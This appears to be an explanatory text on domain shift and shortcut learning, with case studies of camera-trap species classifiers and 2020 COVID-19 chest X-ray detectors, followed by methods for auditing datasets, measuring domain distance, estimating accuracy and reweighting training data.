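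Detectors work better in new places when they are trained on pictures with very varied backgrounds. *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images* compared detectors trained on public photographs with detectors trained on camera-trap pictures, testing both on pictures from the Serengeti. Those trained on public photographs scored 82 to 89 out of 100, and those trained on camera-trap pictures scored 39 to 67. A detector trained on camera-trap pictures of the same warthog subspecies as in the test scored 54, while one trained on public photographs of pigs scored 89.

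Varied training pictures also helped a model that recognises bighorn sheep. According to AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025), it did about as well at new sites in the same region as at its training sites, provided the training pictures had enough different backgrounds. It reached almost 90% accuracy with 10,000 training pictures. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model for Gabon that was right 90% of the time at 227 camera stations not used in its training. Neither result isolates the effect of the number of cameras, so it remains unclear how many a project needs.

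### Widely used models at new sites

Ecologists can now download models trained on far more data than one project could collect. Google trained SpeciesNet on more than 65 million pictures, and it has over 2,000 labels. DeepFaune, from a French consortium of more than 50 partners, covers European animals. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) tested both on 20,212 pictures from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project, and fine-tuned two versions of DeepFaune on 28 kinds of British animal. In the second column below, a broader answer, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel, counts as correct where DeepFaune has no label for the species.

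| Accuracy, % | Exact species | Species or accepted group |
|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5 | 91.4 |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

DeepFaune scored only 56.5% mostly because its labels leave out many British species, though it recognises British animals well. SpeciesNet often gave an answer that was correct but too general, such as "deer family" for a roe deer, which counts as wrong in both columns. Fine-tuning on British pictures mainly taught the model which names to use, and did not make it better than DeepFaune at telling the broader groups apart.

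DeepFaune-UK v1.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on held-out crops from its own corpus, against 0.85 on MammalWeb. Part of the drop comes from species with very few pictures. Muntjac, a small deer, appears in only three MammalWeb pictures, and the model missed all three, which gives the species an F1 of zero. Without muntjac and red squirrel, which also has only three pictures, the macro-F1 is 0.91. The MammalWeb test also required the model to find the animals and recognise empty pictures. It reported an animal in 848 of the 2,857 pictures labelled empty, because the detector had wrongly marked something and the classifier has no "empty" label.

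More pictures from the familiar sites again added little. Fine-tuning on about 150 crops per class gave 88.7% accuracy on MammalWeb, and using ten times as many gave 87.9%.

A model's accuracy can differ greatly from one camera to the next. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, on cropped pictures from 546 cameras, telling it which species to expect at each one. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The model's confidence only moderately predicted where it would do well, so users can't rely on it to decide which cameras need attention.

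### Labelling pictures from the new camera

Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled pictures from the new camera can make the model worse, even though those pictures should fix the mismatch. Jeon and colleagues followed 20 of the cameras over time. After each interval of about a month or more, they fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on pictures from the next interval.

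| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without fine-tuning | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on earlier pictures | 53.2% |
| Adjusted fine-tuning on earlier pictures | 82.2% |
| Adjusted fine-tuning on pictures from all periods | 90.4% |

The model fails partly because a camera photographs a few species very often and others hardly at all. The two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures at an average camera, so the model learns to favour them. The backgrounds and the mix of animals also change with the seasons, so new pictures from a fixed camera can differ from the ones used for training.

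The adjusted method trains only a small set of added weights, which preserves more of what the model had already learned, and corrects for how common each species is in the training pictures. In a separate test, neither change helped much alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.6 points at the ten cameras where BioCLIP 2 had originally been least accurate, but by only about 0.1 at the other ten. At five of the 20 cameras, even the adjusted method made the model worse.

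A few early pictures may not be enough for fine-tuning. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, a model whose fine-tuning stopped a quarter of the way through averaged 73.1% on later pictures, compared with 76.2% for the model without fine-tuning. When fine-tuning stopped three-quarters of the way through, the model reached 82.7%. These figures cover different stretches of time, so the comparison is rough.

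### What users should do

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) and Schneider and colleagues recommend testing a model at sites absent from its training data before relying on it. All frames from a burst need to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Separate collections can also overlap. When Fergus compared the MammalWeb pictures with his training archive, he found 1,039 exact copies and had to remove every burst that contained one.

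He advises small teams to label pictures of new sites, new conditions and easily confused species instead of more of the same. If a general model does poorly at a camera, Jeon and colleagues suggest trying their adjusted method first. Given the results at individual cameras, it is sensible to keep some later pictures to check that the update helped.

How much human review a project needs depends on how it will use the labels. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) reports that, at three study sites, species distribution maps based on AI labels closely matched those based on expert labels for most mammals. Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that many other uses still need human review and that very rare or easily confused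 species remain difficult. *Is conservation AI ready?* warns that a classifier with no "unknown" option may label an animal missing from its list as the most similar one on the list.

Mistakes matter most when a label triggers an action, such as setting a trap for invasive grey squirrels. On held-out crops, DeepFaune-UK separated grey squirrels from protected red ones almost perfectly. In the MammalWeb pictures, it labelled all three red squirrel pictures as grey. The three pictures come from a single burst, so they can't show how often this would happen. Fergus recommends that a device triggered by labels act only when the model is highly confident, and only after a test on local pictures of the species the device must not harm.

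## Children's chest X-rays in COVID-19 detectors

In many of the COVID-19 detectors that research teams built in 2020, all the chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection, and all the X-rays of people without it came from others. The source of an X-ray was therefore a perfect clue to its label, whereas the background of a wildlife camera photo is only a partial clue to the animal, because most cameras photograph several species. One popular collection of X-rays from people without COVID-19 contained only small children.

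The teams were in a hurry and had few images of the new disease. Doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, so a program that could detect it on an X-ray would have helped where tests were scarce. Training one also required X-rays of people without the disease, and the children's collection was free to download.

### A high score from telling adults from children

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a study by Narin and colleagues that used 50 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and, from a collection of children's X-rays, 50 of healthy lungs. The network classified 98% of held-out images correctly.

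Suppose a classifier had learned only to tell adults from children, which is much easier than finding signs of an infection. If all the COVID-19 patients were adults, it would label all 100 images correctly. At a clinic where 100 of 1,000 adult patients have COVID-19, the same classifier would flag all 1,000. Its recall and false positive rate would both be 100%, and its accuracy would be 10%. The corpus has no adults without COVID-19, so no split of it into training and test images could reveal the problem.

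The 98% score doesn't show whether Narin's network used age, but radiologists' results are a reason for suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, radiologists looked for COVID-19 pneumonia in X-rays of 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. They found 50.6% of the cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the other patients. Separating COVID-19 from healthy lungs is an easier task, but near-perfect scores on a disease that experts often miss should be checked further.

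### Where the images came from

The children's X-rays come from Kermany and colleagues' pneumonia dataset, whose patients were aged one to five. In 2017 Paul Mooney used 5,863 of the images for a competition on Kaggle, a data-science site. Many later papers call the collection the Mooney dataset and don't mention that the patients are children, according to *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020).

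Most teams took their COVID-19 images from a public repository started by Cohen and colleagues, which gathers figures from scientific papers and pictures uploaded by doctors around the world. It held just 144 frontal X-rays when Maguolo and Nanni used it. It probably has too many severe or unusual cases, because doctors tend to publish those.

Some teams took each class from a different source, with one collection for COVID-19, another for healthy lungs and a third for other kinds of pneumonia. Others merged existing collections and released the result under a new name, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one combined several collections without realising that one already contained another. Anyone who trained on a merged collection and tested on one of its parts could be testing on the training images. One team reported an outside test on a collection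 that included both of the datasets it had trained on.

Merging datasets also makes it harder to notice that some of the X-rays are of children. The folders in a combined collection are labelled "COVID-19", "pneumonia" and "normal", and many public collections don't give patients' ages.

### What the 2020 review found

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January 1 to October 3, 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant from the title or abstract and 319 still did after a full reading. Only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. (The version published in 2021 counts 62, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.)

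| Finding | Papers, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one respect | 54 |
| Tested only on data from the same source as the training data | 47 |
| High risk of bias from the choice of patients | 45 |
| Used the children's collection for comparison | 16 |

Sixteen of the 61 papers used small children as controls, but most of the 61 worked with CT scans. Only 22 diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays, and four more used X-rays to predict how the disease would develop, so the children probably appeared in more than half of the X-ray papers. Michael Roberts, the review's lead author, said that the only useful thing a model trained this way could do was tell children from adults.

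In their review, Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models in the 61 papers they assessed in detail was of potential clinical use. They excluded the other 258 papers because of poor documentation, not because they had found the models to be bad, and some of those papers had appeared in leading journals. Twelve of the 61 tested their models on truly separate data, but Roberts and colleagues found other faults in them.

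### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could recognise the source of an X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They used images from the COVID-19 repository, the children's collection and two large American collections, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set and CheXpert. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square of up to 300 pixels over the centre, leaving the edges visible. Then they trained AlexNet, a 2012 network also used in the ImageNet comparisons, to identify each image's source.

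In a second experiment, the network had to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, again with the lungs removed from the images. This time the researchers left one comparison collection out of the training data and used it for the test. Since the images showed almost nothing of the disease, an AUROC near 0.5 would have indicated a fair test.

| COVID-19 images compared with | AUROC, both sources in training | AUROC, comparison source new |
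|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.928 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.62 |
| Children's collection | 0.993 | 0.36–0.42 |

The network could distinguish the collections almost perfectly when the images came from sources it had seen in training. It still could after the researchers evened out the contrast and cropped the images to hide their original proportions, although that test used smaller square images. A COVID-19 detector trained on the same mixture could therefore reach an AUROC above 0.9 with no information about the disease.

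Scores are much lower on new sources, and the score on the children's collection is worse than chance. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the COVID-19 images, which come from all over the world, have no distinctive look, so the network learned what the NIH and CheXpert images look like and labelled everything else as COVID-19. The children's X-rays looked even less like those American images than the COVID-19 images did. In this experiment, the network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19. A detector that behaved this way at a new hospital would flag most patients, whatever their age.

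The experiment shows that the shortcut was available, but not that detectors trained on whole X-rays used it. It also can't separate age from other differences in the children's images, such as the equipment used and how the files were saved.

### Which parts of the image the detectors used

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined detectors trained on whole images. They copied the design of the published models but didn't use the children's collection. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from the COVID-19 repository with 112,120 from the NIH, whose patients were 47 years old on average. If age were the only problem, using the NIH X-rays instead of the children's would have largely removed it.

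The researchers meant their second dataset to be better than the first. Its COVID-19 and comparison images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different collections and periods. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

The AUROC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the training dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half of the performance, which is right if performance is measured as the gain over chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Models trained on the Valencian images also failed on the other dataset, so taking images from a single region did not prevent the problem. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in how the datasets define a case doesn't explain the drop.

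To find out what the models relied on, the researchers made maps of the pixels that most affected each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted:

- the letters or tokens that mark the patient's left or right side
- arrows and other notes added for publication
- the edges and corners of the image
- the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the position of the shoulders

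Maps like these can mislead, so the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the other. Hardly any of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold.

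The developers of COVID-Net, a well-known detector, had made similar maps and come to the opposite conclusion. *COVID-Net (2020)* reports that the model mainly used areas in the lungs, and shows several example X-rays. Janizek has explained that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of images, and that the problems become clear only over many. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), multiple hospitals installed COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether any used it to treat patients. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

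### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Researchers already knew about this problem before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from both sources and from Indiana University's network. Their pneumonia detector could identify a hospital by a metal token.

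| Trained on | AUROC, NIH | AUROC, Mount Sinai | AUROC, both together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined set but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could do well on the combined set by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score. A rule that scored patients only by hospital, without using the X-ray, reached 0.861.

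Zech and colleagues stress the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.815 is still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so training on both hospitals may have helped there. The 0.931 was misleading because it would have led a buyer to expect far too much. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

A separate network trained to name the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Covering the metal tokens would not have prevented this. When the researchers divided 100 of the NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network could tell images from Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department every time. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was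 more common on the wards, so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Every training cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
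|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the model scored on held-out images from the hospitals it was trained on. But the models trained on unbalanced cohorts all did worse on the Indiana images than the model trained on the balanced one. A developer who chose among the five models by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The COVID-19 corpora of 2020 were even more unbalanced, with a COVID-19 rate of 100% in one source and 0% in the others.

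### Models that held up better elsewhere

When pneumonia rates were equal, the score was almost the same in Indiana as at the training hospitals. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend a similar approach for new data, in which every hospital in a study contributes patients both with and without the disease.

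Datasets curated by medical professionals seem to have fewer shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small test models that each look for one kind of shortcut in a dataset. Image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but the models detected no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts that the models weren't built to detect.

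Detectors also tend to score lower when researchers collect their own X-rays instead of merging public ones. Maguolo and Nanni mention one such detector, from a team led by Castiglioni, that had an AUROC of 0.80.

Developers can train a model to ignore a known shortcut if the shortcut isn't perfectly linked to the disease. Very ill patients often can't stand for the usual X-ray from behind, so technicians take it from the front, which makes the view a clue to how sick someone is. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia model whose predictions didn't depend on the view, and it outperformed an ordinary model at other hospitals. This method doesn't work when all the COVID-19 images in a corpus come from one source, because a model that ignored everything connected with the source would also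 have to ignore the disease.

A commercial pneumonia detector performed well (AUROC 0.923) on the 948 emergency patients mentioned above. It found 95.4% of the patients with signs of pneumonia and wrongly flagged 34% of the rest. Its task was to find cloudy areas in the lungs, and the radiologists who labeled the X-rays looked for the same areas. DeGrave and colleagues recommend such labels, which describe what is visible on the X-ray, over laboratory test results.

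Adult and child X-rays can also be combined without letting a model use age as a shortcut. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) pretrained a pneumonia model for children on 224,316 X-rays of adults, then fine-tuned it on 4,172 of children. Because the fine-tuning images were all of children, the model could not learn at that stage to tell the labels apart by whether the patient was an adult or a child. They then tested it on two other collections of children's X-rays.

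A model can do well at another hospital without having learned to recognise the disease, because some shortcuts work across hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube, pass a test at every hospital and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

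### More recent failures

Cropping X-rays to the lungs doesn't fully remove the bias introduced by the choice of database. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux, who added a step to isolate the lungs and still found this bias in the results.

Performance can also fall when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 detector on X-rays of 9,860 patients from one institution, taken up to February 2021. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out images from this set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022.

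*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports a recent failure at outside hospitals that involves patient records instead of images. The model estimates health risks in pregnancy from measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose. Its AUROC was 0.964 on the Asian data it came from and 0.865 on 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals. Among the third of patients with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. In Nigeria, models trained on one public collection scored 0.920, while models trained on another scored 0.816.

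### Checking a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool built by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool checks a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. For every recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, it calculates two numbers.

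Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given A),

where A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In Narin's corpus, half the images show COVID-19, so the uncertainty about the label is one bit. If all the COVID-19 patients were adults, knowing whether a patient was an adult would reduce it to zero. Age group would then have a utility of 1, the maximum.

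Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. The tool sets aside part of the dataset, trains a network on the rest to predict the attribute, and checks its predictions against the true values in the part set aside. It repeats this until every image has been tested. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both numbers are high, since a model can't use something it can't detect.

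Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's size is unrelated to cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic the image came from. The network could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gives an example of the danger in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. A cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler, so a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer and then be used on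 smartphone photographs without one.

To test how much a shortcut with a utility as small as 0.05 could reduce performance, the researchers added an artificial mark with about the same utility to the training images, then tested the model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and few real shortcuts reverse completely.

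The tool also works on text and tables. In medical notes that the researchers checked for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A low utility for race or skin colour means only that the attribute is a poor shortcut to the label, not that a model will work equally well for everyone.

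Only someone who knows the disease can tell a shortcut from a real symptom, which would also score highly on both measures. The tool also can't assess an attribute that nobody recorded, so it couldn't have assessed age in COVID-19 collections that didn't include it.

Those collections would also have caused a problem for G-AUDIT. When a disease changes how an image looks, G-AUDIT measures detectability separately within each label, so that signs of the disease don't reveal the attribute. If all the patients with COVID-19 are adults and all the others are children, each label contains only one age group, and this step can't show whether age is visible in the image. The utility score would still have given a warning. Anyone who merges two collections also knows which one each image came from, so they can enter the source as an attribute even if they have no ages.

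## Testing whether a corpus fits, and what to do when it does not

The tool that audits medical datasets checks for shortcuts inside a corpus. To test whether a corpus fits a target domain, developers also need information about that domain. A written description is the easiest to get, followed by unlabelled items and then labelled ones.

### Reading the documentation

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it should and should not be used for, and who maintains it. Bandy and Vincent later used this format for BookCorpus. Some of the questions bear directly on domain mismatch, such as when the data were collected, which groups of people they include (by age, for example), and whether they are a sample of something larger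 and, if so, how anyone checked that the sample was representative.

Bender and Friedman made a similar proposal for text and speech in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). They want a corpus's documentation to state which variety of a language it contains, who wrote or spoke it, for what audience, in what genre and on what topics. It should also describe the people who labelled the corpus, because differences in labelling habits can cause concept shift even between similar texts.

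Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list measures that can reduce risk in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, without recommending any in particular. They include such documentation because it reveals a dataset's limits in advance. They write that this information gets lost when organisations share data without adequate documentation, and when people who don't know the field merge data from different sources. Both problems affected the children's X-rays used in COVID-19 detectors.

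Documentation can show that two domains differ, but not how much the difference will reduce a model's accuracy. Someone who knew that most of ImageNet's photographs came from a few rich countries could have expected a model trained on them to do worse elsewhere, but could not have predicted how often it would fail in a Nepalese home.

### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

With unlabelled items from the target domain, developers can measure how different the two domains look. They take equal numbers of source and target items, mark each with its domain, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turn the classifier's error into a distance. If it gets the domain wrong for a share e of held-out items, the estimated distance is

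d = 2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, so the distance is 0. An error of 0.05 gives a distance of 1.8, and a perfect classifier gives the maximum, 2.

In a test on Amazon reviews of several kinds of product, classifiers trained on categories more distant from clothing made more mistakes about whether a clothing review was positive.

A large distance can be harmless, because the domain classifier can use any difference between the corpora, including ones that don't matter for the task. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could nearly always tell the two training hospitals apart, which corresponds to a distance of almost 2. Yet when pneumonia was equally common at both, a model trained on both did about as well at a third hospital as at the first two, even though the third hospital's images were probably just as easy to tell apart from theirs.

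Two domains can be a small distance apart despite concept shift, because the distance is measured without labels for the task. The invented crime classifier checks only for "inspector" and "court". A domain classifier limited to the same two words does best by labeling a text "news" if it contains "court" but not "inspector", and "novel" otherwise. It is wrong 47.3% of the time, so the distance is 0.11. The two domains nearly match by this measure, but the crime classifier finds only 3% of the crime articles in the news.

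It therefore helps to check which features the domain classifier uses, as well as the distance between the domains. If the classifier relies on page headers, developers can remove them and measure the distance again. If it relies on words that the task also depends on, they should check whether those words mean the same thing in both domains.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a classifier trained in one domain can do in another. For any rule h that the training could have chosen, with high probability,

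εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½D + c + λ.

The terms are as follows:

- εₜ(h) and εₛ(h) are the rule's error rates in the target and source domains.
- D is a stricter version of the distance d. For any two of the available rules, compare how often they disagree in the source domain with how often they disagree in the target domain. D is twice the largest difference between those two rates, estimated from unlabelled items.
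- c allows for the error in estimating D from a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.
- λ is the lowest total, source error plus target error, that any single available rule achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. If h is wrong on a target item, then either h* is wrong on it too or the two rules disagree. So h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which they disagree in the target domain. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most ½D. Whenever they disagree on a source item, at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with c covering the uncertainty about D.

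Measuring λ requires labelled target data, because λ includes h*'s error in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of this data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews, they assumed that λ was small because words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware. Developers need a similar reason to believe that one rule can work in both domains.

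The invented example shows how loose the bound can be. The crime classifier's error on novels is 15.6%, ½D is 5.4 points and λ is 37.4 points. The frequencies are exact, so c is zero and the bound on the error on news is 58.4%. The actual error is 21.8%. The bound is correct but useless here, since tossing a coin would give an error of about 50%.

On real data, c is often far larger. Ben-David and colleagues used classifiers with 1,600 word features and had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product category. With 5,000 reviews from each domain, the formula for c gives about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The bound is more useful for explaining why more source data or a smaller distance can't make a classifier accurate when λ is large.

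### Labelling a sample from the target domain

A random sample of target items, labelled by the target domain's own rules, measures performance directly. If a classifier is right about 156 of 200 items, its accuracy is 78%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 · √(0.78 · 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.057,

or about 6 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Recall is harder to measure because it depends only on the items that have the property. If 20% of the 200 sampled items are positive, recall is estimated from only 40 items, and a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The other 160 items are too few to confirm a false positive rate of 1%. Even if the classifier flags none of them, the true rate could be almost 2%.

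Two hundred labeled news articles would still be enough to show that the crime classifier's recall is lower on news than on novels. At the 30% recall measured on novels, it should find about 12 of the sample's 40 crime articles, but it would find about one. If its recall were still 30%, it would find one or none in only about one sample in 87,000. The sample's accuracy might not reveal the problem, because the classifier's accuracy is only about six points lower on news than on novels.

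These calculations assume that the items are independent. Two hundred camera-trap pictures from ten bursts may provide little more information than ten pictures, and 200 X-rays from one hospital can't show how a model will do at another. When positives are rare, developers can label a larger share of the items the model flagged, as long as they weight the results back to the true proportions. They still have to label many unflagged items, because the missed cases are among them.

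What to measure also depends on the target domain. Tan and colleagues say that developers of a chatbot that helps people complete tasks should test how well it handles misspellings, dialects and unusual grammar, as well as how often it succeeds on held-out examples. Gipiškis and colleagues list public benchmarks for testing models in conditions unlike their training. Using these benchmarks saves labelling, but a model that scores well on them may still score poorly on the developer's own unusual data.

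### Predicting accuracy without labels

Since labelling takes time and money, researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled items. Many methods use the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the items to which it assigns 80% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues refined this idea in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a model is 90% accurate on held-out source data. Developers find the confidence level that 90% of those items exceed, then measure what share of target items exceed it. If 70% do, they predict 70% accuracy on the target data. Other methods train several models on the same corpus and estimate accuracy from how often the models agree on target items.

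A model's confidence is least reliable on the inputs for which developers most need it. Gipiškis and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to be both less accurate and overconfident on rare kinds of input. Under concept shift, confidence can even rise as accuracy falls. The crime classifier is perfectly calibrated on novels, where its average confidence and its accuracy are both 84.4%. On news, its average confidence is 85.0% and its accuracy is 78.2%.

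No method can avoid this problem in general. Garg and colleagues show that every prediction of this kind depends on an assumption about how the domains differ, because unlabelled items alone do not determine the correct labels.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed this limit. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget et al., 2025) describes a statistical test that compares signals such as the model's confidence on test data and on users' data, and warns if accuracy has probably dropped by more than a chosen margin. The paper reports that the test reliably detects drops caused by covariate shift. Concept shift can leave those signals unchanged, so the test can miss it.

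In 2026, Shen and colleagues tested a detector of machine-written text on unfamiliar domains. It gave near-certain scores to 99.4% of the texts, but only 69% of those near-certain answers were right. Its average confidence must have been at least 94%, so a developer who used that confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by about 25 points.

A small labelled sample can improve such predictions. Sun, Fan and Chen (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Text Classification via Model Risk Analysis*, train a second model to rank a classifier's answers by how likely they are to be wrong. This model uses readable rules, such as one that assigns a text to a category if the text is close to the category's centre and at least four of its five nearest neighbours belong to that category. An answer that conflicts with the rules is rated more likely to be wrong. The second model learns from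 the labelled target texts how much weight to give each rule in the new domain. The researchers then fine-tune the classifier to reduce the estimated risk of error. They report considerably better results than existing methods.

### Reweighting the corpus

Under covariate shift, the corpus has the right labels, but its mix of inputs is wrong. Developers can correct the mix by making some items count for more during training.

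Let L(x, y) be the loss, the penalty for the model's answer to input x when the right label is y. Write pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) for how often x occurs in the source and target domains. The average loss in the target domain is

Σ pₜ(x) · p(y given x) · L(x, y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by pₛ(x) gives

Σ pₛ(x) · p(y given x) · [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · L(x, y).

The target loss is an average of the loss over the source domain in which each item has the weight w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x). Developers can therefore estimate the target loss from source data and train the model to reduce it. They can get the weights from the domain classifier described above. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of items from each domain and gives an item a probability q of coming from the target, the item's weight is q / (1 − q).

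The price is a smaller effective corpus. Suppose 2% of 1,000 novel excerpts resemble news, and half the texts in the target domain do. The 20 news-like excerpts each get a weight of 0.50 / 0.02 = 25, and the other 980 get 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 0.51. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (20 · 25² + 980 · 0.51²) ≈ 78.

So the weighted corpus is only as informative as about 78 equally weighted excerpts, and 20 excerpts carry half its total weight. One wrong label among those 20 counts as much as 49 wrong labels among the rest. If the corpus contained no news-like excerpts, weighting could not make up for their absence.

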